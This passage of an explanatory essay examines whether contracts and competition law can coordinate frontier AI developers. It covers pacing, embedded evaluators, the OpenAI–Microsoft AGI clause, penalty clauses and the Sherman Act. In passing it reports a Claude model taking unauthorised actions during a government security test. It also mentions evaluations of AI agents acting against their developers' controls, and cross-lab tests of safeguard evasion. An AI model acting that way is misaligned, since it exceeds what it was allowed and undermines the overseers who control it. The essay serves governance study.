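# Can existing law coordinate the development of very large AI systems by many organisations?

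## What would the law have to do, and for whom?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are examples. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text, code and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until it performs well. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

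These companies compete hard, but many of their staff doubt that competition alone will keep the technology safe. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Ordinary law may already provide some of them, but whether they would work depends on whom they must bind and what they must require.

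### From chips to release

Claude, a family of models made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, is a convenient case because Anthropic published a 318-page prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

The chain starts with chips. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had agreed with Google and the chip company Broadcom on several gigawatts of new capacity, due from 2027. It also said that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. The companies that design and sell these chips strongly influence how many there are and who gets them first.

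Anthropic rents most of this hardware in other companies' data centres. Its main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in 2026 it added SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the rival model Grok. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that the company had committed at least $542 billion to future computing and infrastructure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they could put their own need for computers first, and that they may learn enough about its business to inform their own strategies. Because they control computing capacity, they can delay a training run or make it more expensive, but they do not decide what the model learns.

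A partner's investment usually doesn't buy it a vote either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners are the main holders of its non-voting shares. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects a majority of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. A supplier that wants to influence how Anthropic builds Claude therefore has to do so mostly through the terms of supply.

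Data companies come next. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) names Scale AI and Mercor as firms that find and label training material for developers. The developer makes the choices that matter most for safety: what to train on, which safeguards to add, when to stop and when to sell. Outside evaluators then test the resulting model or examine the company while it works. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. Evaluators influence what the developer and the public know about a model, but they have no power of their own to hold it back.

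Amazon, Google and Microsoft are near the start of the supply chain and also near its end, where all three sell access to Claude through their cloud platforms. Their customers adapt the model and build it into products. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a healthcare app company that fine-tunes another firm's language model (trains it further on new data). A flaw in an update to the original model can then spread into many products whose makers had no part in it. Those makers may also find it hard to switch supplier. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that model companies can lock customers in by bundling their own developer tools with their models.

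Knowledge and power are divided among the parties in this chain. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less expert than its developer, yet they customise it for the settings where harm occurs. Users know their own purposes best but may know nothing of the model's weak points. The paper adds that nobody controls the whole chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, in its account of European law, that a firm building on someone else's model depends on the developer's assurances about how the model behaves. Governments can also intervene from outside the chain. In 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls.

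### Three meanings of "coordinate"

People who call for coordination among these organisations may have quite different things in mind.

One form of coordination is joint building, in which several organisations pool money, computers, data or staff to make one system. OpenAI promised something similar in 2018, when it said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first. The supply chain behind Anthropic's Claude is also close to joint building, although the suppliers mostly sell to Anthropic and do not share ownership of the model.

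Common rules are safety requirements that apply equally to developers working separately. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed several in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's. These requirements would not limit how fast a developer that met them could proceed.

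Pacing means limiting how fast developers improve or release models, without stopping all development. The November essay also gives an example of this, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to help build its successors. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) listed common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress as separate items for democratic countries to arrange. He conceded that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

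The distinction matters because a law that helps with one aim can hinder another. Organisations would naturally use contracts to build together, but a contract that pools two rivals' computers may well speed up progress. Competition law protects customers by limiting cooperation between rivals, which makes it risky for them to slow down together. In September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to do so. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

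The categories overlap somewhat. Amodei also wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is a common rule in form, but it would also act as a brake on any developer whose safety work lags.

### Why rivals find it hard to be careful

A company might not work more slowly and safely even if it believes that would be better. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why. Safety testing takes time and money. In a race where first place pays best, a developer can gain by cutting back on testing to move ahead of its rivals, who then have a reason to cut back too. All may end up in much the same positions as before, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated but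 each expects to gain by not cooperating.

Askell and colleagues described the situation as a game between two developers and used letters for the payoffs. Invented numbers make the game easier to follow. Each developer chooses to be careful or fast, and higher numbers are better for that developer.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
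| **A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. A gets one more point by being fast in both cases, and the same reasoning holds for B, so both go fast and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had been careful.

Trusting the other developer to be careful does not remove the incentive to go fast here. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, A expects 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* points from being careful and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* from going fast, so going fast is better by one point whatever *p* is. If a court or regulator is certain to take more than one point from any developer that goes fast, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the other developer does.

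The authority is unlikely to catch every fast developer. If it catches only a quarter of them, the expected loss is a quarter of the sanction, so the sanction must exceed 4 to outweigh the one-point gain. That is more than everything a lone fast developer wins. If the authority also wrongly punishes 5% of careful developers, the difference in the chance of punishment between the two choices falls to 20 percentage points, and the sanction must exceed 5. Better inspection is therefore worth as much as heavier fines, and perhaps more, since a company cannot pay more than it has.

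Askell and colleagues were cautious about how well the game describes the real industry. They assumed at least a moderate advantage to moving first, and noted that in many markets latecomers do better. Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them reasons to build trust and to fear retaliation, and they can choose how much care to take. Drug companies have strong reasons to hurry as well, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. The paper considers the most plausible explanation to be that regulation, liability and market pressure already make them bear more of the cost of failure.

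Amodei's "Race to the Top" argument is more hopeful. He says that recruits and customers reward responsible practices, which competitors then copy. In the table, this would give the lone fast developer less than 4. If it got only 2.5, A would do best to be careful whenever it thought B more than two-thirds likely to be careful too, and an institution might only need to give each side good evidence about the other. But Amodei grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and the signatories of the July statement cited "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the textbook name for a game with the payoffs in the table.

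### One company slows down

Companies have nevertheless slowed down unilaterally. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks in August, also because something had gone wrong.

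On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

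It looks much smaller in the estimates of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. He added that this is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones, and the group expects this to have a larger effect. If Anthropic did this throughout the period of rapid automation, the group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

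These are uncertain forecasts from people who favour a pause, and they don't measure the security work that Anthropic said the delay was for. Six weeks of that work may be worthwhile even if the capabilities arrive on nearly the same day. But the delay did little to pace development, and it bound nobody else. It was also hard for outsiders to check. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the prospectus that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would not otherwise pace frontier development unless the whole industry did.

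### Five tasks for a legal tool

To coordinate these organisations, a legal tool must bind everyone who matters, monitor what they do, settle disputes over evidence, enforce its rules, and revise them in time.

Which organisations the law must cover depends on its aim. For joint building, it must cover the partners. For common rules and pacing, it must cover every developer near the frontier, since any developer left out could gain an advantage by going faster. Nolan makes the same point about the July statement, writing that the companies want a neutral party that can hold all of them to the same rules at the same time. How far abroad the rules must reach is disputed. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones and appears to think that domestic measures could make the risk very small. Lifland believes that many years of slower progress are needed,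 and therefore probably an agreement with China. Developers can also move to another country, and once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, run and modify it.

The detection rate in the game represents the ability to see what developers do. Much of the relevant conduct happens inside the company before any product exists, where customers and competitors can't see it.

Even with full access, honest experts may disagree about whether the evidence shows that a model is safe enough to release. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls about blocking a model are very hard to avoid, given the present state of risk assessment. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials do not make them arbitrarily or in secret. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that developers may use for AI research. A cap would replace some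 of the judgement with measurement, but somebody would still have to decide which computing counts as research.

Enforcement needs either a penalty large enough to matter to companies that commit hundreds of billions of dollars to computers, or a power to stop the conduct. Amodei would let the government block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. The timing of enforcement matters as much as the size of the penalty, because a judgment that comes after a rival has taken the lead does not restore the careful developer's position.

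Rules also go out of date. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A waiting period that seemed long when a legislature chose it could soon cover much more progress than anyone planned for. This is presumably why Amodei would let an agency lengthen it.

The law has several instruments for these tasks. A treaty is a binding agreement between states, and it normally affects companies only through what each state then does at home. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it binds everyone it covers whether or not they agreed to it. A regulator is a public body that applies a statute day to day, often with power to write detailed rules, inspect and penalise. Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue those responsible, typically for failing to take reasonable care. *On Dario's Second Pacing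 the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval a passage in which Amodei wants tort law to continue alongside any new regulation. A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce, usually only between the parties who chose to make it.

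## How far can contracts bind the organisations involved?

AI companies already depend on one another through contracts worth tens of billions of dollars. Most of these contracts concern money, computers and intellectual property. A few also affect how large a model a company may build, who may inspect it, or what its users may do with it.

### Cloud deals and the AGI clause

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began in 2019. OpenAI needed capital for computing power but did not want to shift its focus to building products, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. This condition could only work if both companies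 could tell when OpenAI had met it.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced how OpenAI and Microsoft tried to decide when AGI had been achieved. According to documents reported by The Information, a 2023 agreement treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged.

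Two months later they abandoned the idea. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, it keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer an exclusive one. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI must still offer its products first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need, but it may also sell them through any other cloud. None of the announced terms covers how carefully OpenAI builds its models.

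The October 2025 version of the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI included something close to pacing. It limited the training compute of Microsoft's models if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI. The companies set those limits well above the largest systems of the time, so the limits probably slowed nothing, but they show that two companies can write a compute cap into a commercial contract. The April 2026 announcement does not mention a cap.

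The same two companies could also remove any term they had agreed to. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm's account, describes how Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI bought capacity on Amazon's chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement, but it took no legal action and then signed new terms. Companies that depend heavily on each other have good reasons to renegotiate before they sue. They could renegotiate a safety promise in such a contract in the same way, without the public's consent.

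Suppliers of computing power could in principle require developers to accept safety terms. Shishene Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships, says it found that Microsoft and Amazon had in effect tied their investments to spending on their own clouds. She also points out that a supplier can see a developer's usage and training schedules, so it could enforce a limit on computing. But suppliers earn money by selling more computing, and some also compete with the developers they supply.

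### Licences, and users who ignore them

Developers also control their models through terms of use. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access for breaking its terms, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Anthropic did not need to go to court, because it ran the model on computers it controlled and could close the account itself.

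That remedy fails against users who hide their identity. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how Chinese developers have used deceptive methods to query American models in bulk and train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Anthropic's Fable in developing Kimi K3. Anthropic can block the accounts it finds, but this doesn't undo any training a rival has already done on the answers.

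Open-weight licences are even harder to enforce. The developer of an open-weight model can forbid particular uses and require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions. But once someone has downloaded the model, the developer can't cut off their access by closing an account. It must discover the misuse, identify the user and sue, possibly abroad. Courts also have not settled how far copyright protects a model's weights, and without copyright a developer may have no claim against someone who received a copy and never accepted the terms.

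### What rivals have agreed to share

Direct agreements between frontier developers are much less extensive than their agreements with suppliers. The main standing industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models.

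A member that receives a warning still decides for itself how to respond. Members also share much less than they say they need to. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that worries about competition law had made them "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. According to an article in Just Security, neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member. The article's writers work at an institute that supports a bill to relax competition law.

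OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. VentureBeat reported that reasoning models generally resisted attempts to defeat their safeguards. Anthropic said the exercise helped because there are far too many possible test scenarios for one research team to explore.

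The arrangement required little beyond access and testing. All the models were already on sale, so an alarming result could not have delayed their launch, and neither company promised to fix what the other found. The exercise took place once, and either company could decline to repeat it.

For METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. The four rivals took part in a common assessment without having to show their secrets to one another, though each had a say over which of its non-public information appeared in the report.

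### Evaluators inside the company

Agreements with outside evaluators now go beyond single tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would show the evidence to outsiders, who would publish their reasoned conclusions.

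A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), describes the terms in some detail. Anthropic divides evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic chooses what a narrowly defined study needs, and publication requires its approval. In the second, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions in certain categories, but the evaluators may comment publicly on whether those redactions were justified. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights and much wider access. Six of its staff have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, the architecture of its models, because METR also works for competitors. METR must keep the six separate from its other staff.

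Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company decides what falls within the redaction categories. These terms are an improvement on the previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication. Anthropic did neither, although the review was quite critical. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards.

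In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organisation's access is not comparable to what Altman promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the tasks OpenAI set for all four.

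| Evaluator and host | Scope and access | Publication | Redaction | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | No approval needed | Predefined categories, which Anthropic interprets | Open-ended, as reported |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, studying whether models work against their developers' controls | Two reports | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Four months |
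| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second study of monitoring to follow | Independent | Confidential information | By phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests and a handful of models | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Six weeks from early December |
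| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work proceeds | Confidential information | No end date announced |

OpenAI can also ask for publication to be delayed under the protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Neither 春夏冬 nor EconoTimes mentions a similar right for Anthropic, though checking a report for redactions takes some time in any case. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use before OpenAI repairs it. A delay matters more when the report covers a model still in training, because the company may have moved on to the next model by the time anyone reads it. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models at all, but it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over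 access and redactions.

Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in how outside assessors can talk to staff. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on alignment. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

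The evaluators' best protection is the right to describe their own restrictions. Transluce will report every request for access that OpenAI refuses, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. METR used this right in November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, although they stated their main conclusions freely. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. For that report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just information in the predefined categories it had announced in October.

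Readers then knew that evidence was missing, but they had no right to see it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report and did not get it. He asked again for a confidential copy in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). The committee was not a party to the contract between METR and Anthropic, so any claim it had to the evidence had to come from outside that contract.

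Neither company has to keep its evaluators permanently. Anthropic describes its arrangement as voluntary. 春夏冬's account gives no notice period, but in general a party to an open-ended commercial contract can end it on reasonable notice. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce expire, and although OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller study in early 2027, they have not settled the details. The evaluators can also leave, which would at least be a public signal. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected in September that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The October terms addressed some other concerns, about publication, but did not change this. Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but those examiners do not need the bank's consent to be there.

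Payment could also weaken evaluators' independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace, and Anthropic is discussing trials that METR and other nonprofits would fund. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation work. In the long run, Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government funding, but neither exists yet.

### Building a model by agreement

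Organisations have used both looser and tighter arrangements to build models together. BigScience, which the AI company Hugging Face started in 2021, brought together more than 1,000 volunteer researchers. In 2022 they released BLOOM, an open-weight language model with 176 billion parameters that worked in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The French state provided time on its Jean Zay supercomputer.

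BigScience described itself as "not a consortium nor an officially incorporated entity". It was a large research workshop in which separate groups decided matters such as data, model design and evaluation, while organisers coordinated their work. An ethical charter set out shared values. Participants could leave at any time, and no joint company owned the model, BLOOM, or took responsibility for it. BigScience tried to control later use through a licence that banned certain applications, such as giving medical advice, and required anyone who shared BLOOM or a modified version to pass on the bans. This arrangement was enough to build one research model with donated time and a public supercomputer.

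OpenEuroLLM has firmer obligations. Twenty European universities, companies and computing centres began the three-year project in February 2025 to build open language models for Europe's languages. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and Peter Sarlin of AMD Silo AI is co-lead. Its budget is €37.4 million, including about €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe programme.

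Partners in a project of this kind normally sign two agreements. In the grant agreement, they promise the EU that they will do the work. In the consortium agreement, they settle matters among themselves, such as voting, access to each other's technology and how to resolve disputes. The EU's standard grant terms make partners jointly responsible for the technical work, so if one fails to do its part, the others must arrange for someone to do it without extra money. The funder does not own the results, but it can reduce the grant, recover money, or end the agreement or one partner's participation. These powers give it leverage over members that BigScience's organisers lacked.

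The sums are very small by frontier standards. OpenEuroLLM's budget is less than a hundredth of one percent of the $542 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure, although the project gets supercomputer time separately. States have usually set up much larger joint projects by treaty. Joining a consortium also commits a member only to the shared work, so a company could help build a careful European model while developing its own as fast as it can.

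### Promises about a distant future

Some proposals would bind developers now, before anyone knows who will lead. In the best-known example, OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and assist it. The charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

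A court would probably not enforce the promise in OpenAI's charter to assist a "value-aligned" rival that comes close to building AGI first. A contract normally needs an exchange, in which each side gives or promises something, and no rival gave OpenAI anything for this promise. A rival might argue instead that it had reasonably relied on the charter and been harmed as a result, but a company could hardly plan its business around such an open-ended statement. The court would also have to decide whether the rival was "value-aligned" and how near it was to AGI, and then invent the terms of the assistance. New York's highest court held in *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981) that an agreement to settle an important term later is unenforceable, and the charter leaves nearly every term for later. Even if the breach were clear, a judge would not supervise researchers who were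 helping a competitor against their will.

The windfall clause has better prospects. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a commitment by AI companies to give away part of any profits that reach roughly 1% of the world's economic output or more. If world output were $120 trillion a year, 1% would be $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned. Signing costs a company little today because such profits are so unlikely. If every frontier developer signed, the clause would also reduce what a company gains by winning the race, and so weaken the incentive to be careless.

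Courts can measure profits much more easily than closeness to AGI. A company's promise to donate part of its profits would be an ordinary binding contract if the company signed with a named trust, used a fixed formula and received something in return. A pledge made for nothing in return is less certain to be enforceable, because some American courts enforce such pledges and others require evidence that the charity relied on them. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that US corporate law allows directors to make the commitment. Shareholders might still challenge it once the company owed large sums, and the company would have a strong incentive to move profits to an affiliate that had not signed.

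It might also persuade the other party to change the deal. OpenAI once had something similar to a windfall clause. Its early investors could receive only a limited multiple of their money, and the rest would go to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI and its investors removed those caps in the October 2025 restructuring.

### The price of breaking a promise

Suppose five frontier developers sign a contract in which each promises to test every new model for 90 days before releasing it. Assume for now that competition law allows this. One firm can gain $2 billion by secretly cutting its tests short, and the others would find out half the time. If a firm caught in breach must pay *P*, the expected cost of cheating is 0.5 × *P*, which exceeds the $2 billion gain only if *P* is above $4 billion.

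Contract law does not usually aim to deter in this way. The standard remedy is money that puts the injured parties where they would have been if everyone had kept the promise. If the other four would foreseeably lose a total of $500 million in sales, ordinary damages make the expected cost of cheating only $250 million, and the cheat still gains an average of $1.75 billion. Better inspection doesn't solve the problem, because even if the others caught every breach, the cheat would pay $500 million and keep $1.5 billion.

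The firms could write a payment of more than $4 billion into the contract, but a US court might refuse to enforce it. US courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss, and they strike down an unreasonably large sum as a penalty. This payment would be more than eight times the foreseeable loss. California, where several frontier developers are based, presumes that such clauses in commercial contracts are valid and requires the firm in breach to prove otherwise. But its supreme court held in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998) that the sum must bear a reasonable relationship to the harm the parties could have anticipated.

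The firms might therefore try to show that they anticipated much more harm. A serious accident at one company could lead governments to shut down the others or drive away their customers. If the firms estimated when they signed that skipping the tests created a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the other four firms $40 billion, the expected loss would rise by $4 billion, to $4.5 billion. A payment of that size would deter cheating and match the anticipated loss. It is hard to know whether a judge would accept such an estimate, especially if no accident had happened. Harm to the public would not count directly, because the payment compensates only the parties.

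English law gives organisations more room to set the consequences of a breach. In *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether a clause that applies on breach imposes a detriment "out of all proportion" to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance. Makdessi had sold control of an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. When he broke the promise, he lost later instalments of the price and had to sell his remaining shares cheaply, and the court upheld both terms. In *ParkingEye v Beavis*, decided with it, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park because the operator had a legitimate interest in deterring drivers from doing so, even though it had suffered no direct loss.

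Five AI companies could make a similar argument about deterring unsafe releases. The court in *Makdessi* also considered that well-advised parties with similar bargaining power are usually the best judges of what is legitimate in their contract. A payment above $4 billion would be easier to defend under this test, though a judge could still find it out of all proportion. Even if the companies chose English law for the contract, an American court might refuse to enforce the payment if it regarded it as contrary to local public policy.

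Other remedies may work better than damages. If damages would be inadequate, a court can order a party to keep its promise, and it can more easily order a company not to release a model for 90 days than order it to cooperate. But the other parties must learn of a planned release before it happens. For some deliberate breaches, a court can also make the wrongdoer hand over its profit. A firm that was caught would then lose the whole $2 billion, but if the chance of detection is one-half, the expected loss is only $1 billion. The other firms could instead cut off a firm that cheats from something it needs, such as shared computing or threat information, without waiting for a trial.

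They would also need to agree on what counts as a new model, and OpenAI and Microsoft never settled on a lasting test for AGI, which was a similar problem. A developer that improves its system a little every week may never release anything that clearly starts the 90 days. An expert panel could decide borderline cases if the contract appointed one in advance, but each firm would have to trust it with unreleased work. A sixth developer that never signed could release its model immediately and have three months to win customers from the five that were still testing.

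## When does an agreement between rival developers break competition law?

A contract in which five frontier developers promise to test every new model for 90 days before releasing it may be illegal. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, requires rivals to decide separately what to sell, when and at what price. Developers who promise one another to hold back their products are deciding together when to sell them.

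### Section 1, step by step

In the United States, the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, since committing to one deal rules out others, so courts read section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints.

A plaintiff must first prove an agreement between separate companies. A developer that slows down alone does not break section 1, however large it is. Companies that merely watch each other and behave alike do not break it either. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), subscribers sued regional telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the subscribers had described parallel behaviour without enough facts to suggest an agreement.

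Companies can form an agreement without signing anything or even meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on cheaper cinemas. They largely did so. The government had no direct proof that the distributors had discussed the plan among themselves, but the Supreme Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor knew that the others had received the same invitation and that the plan depended on everyone joining. Courts still look for this sort of evidence, especially conduct that would make no commercial sense for a company unless its rivals did the same.

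The court then decides how to judge the agreement. Some kinds are illegal per se, meaning the court condemns them without considering their reasons or effects. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as the typical cases. If two developers agreed on a minimum price for their safest models so that both could afford more safety research, their agreement would probably fall under this rule, and the court would not consider the research as a justification.

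Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court described the usual sequence in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show that the agreement also benefits competition, such as through a better product or lower costs. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved those benefits with less harm. Otherwise, the court weighs the harm against the benefits.

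Courts usually apply this second, gentler test when rivals build something together. Felstead cites an appeals judge, Frank Easterbrook, who regarded the rule of reason as the normal test when partners become more productive by combining their work. Two developers that pooled their computers to build a tool for testing models would be producing something, so a court would consider how useful it was.

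The choice of test matters because the penalties are severe. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and each company in a conspiracy can be liable for the whole amount. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges, which it normally reserves for per se offences. State attorneys general can sue too, and a federal administration that favours the agreement cannot stop them.

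### Why a pause resembles a cut in output

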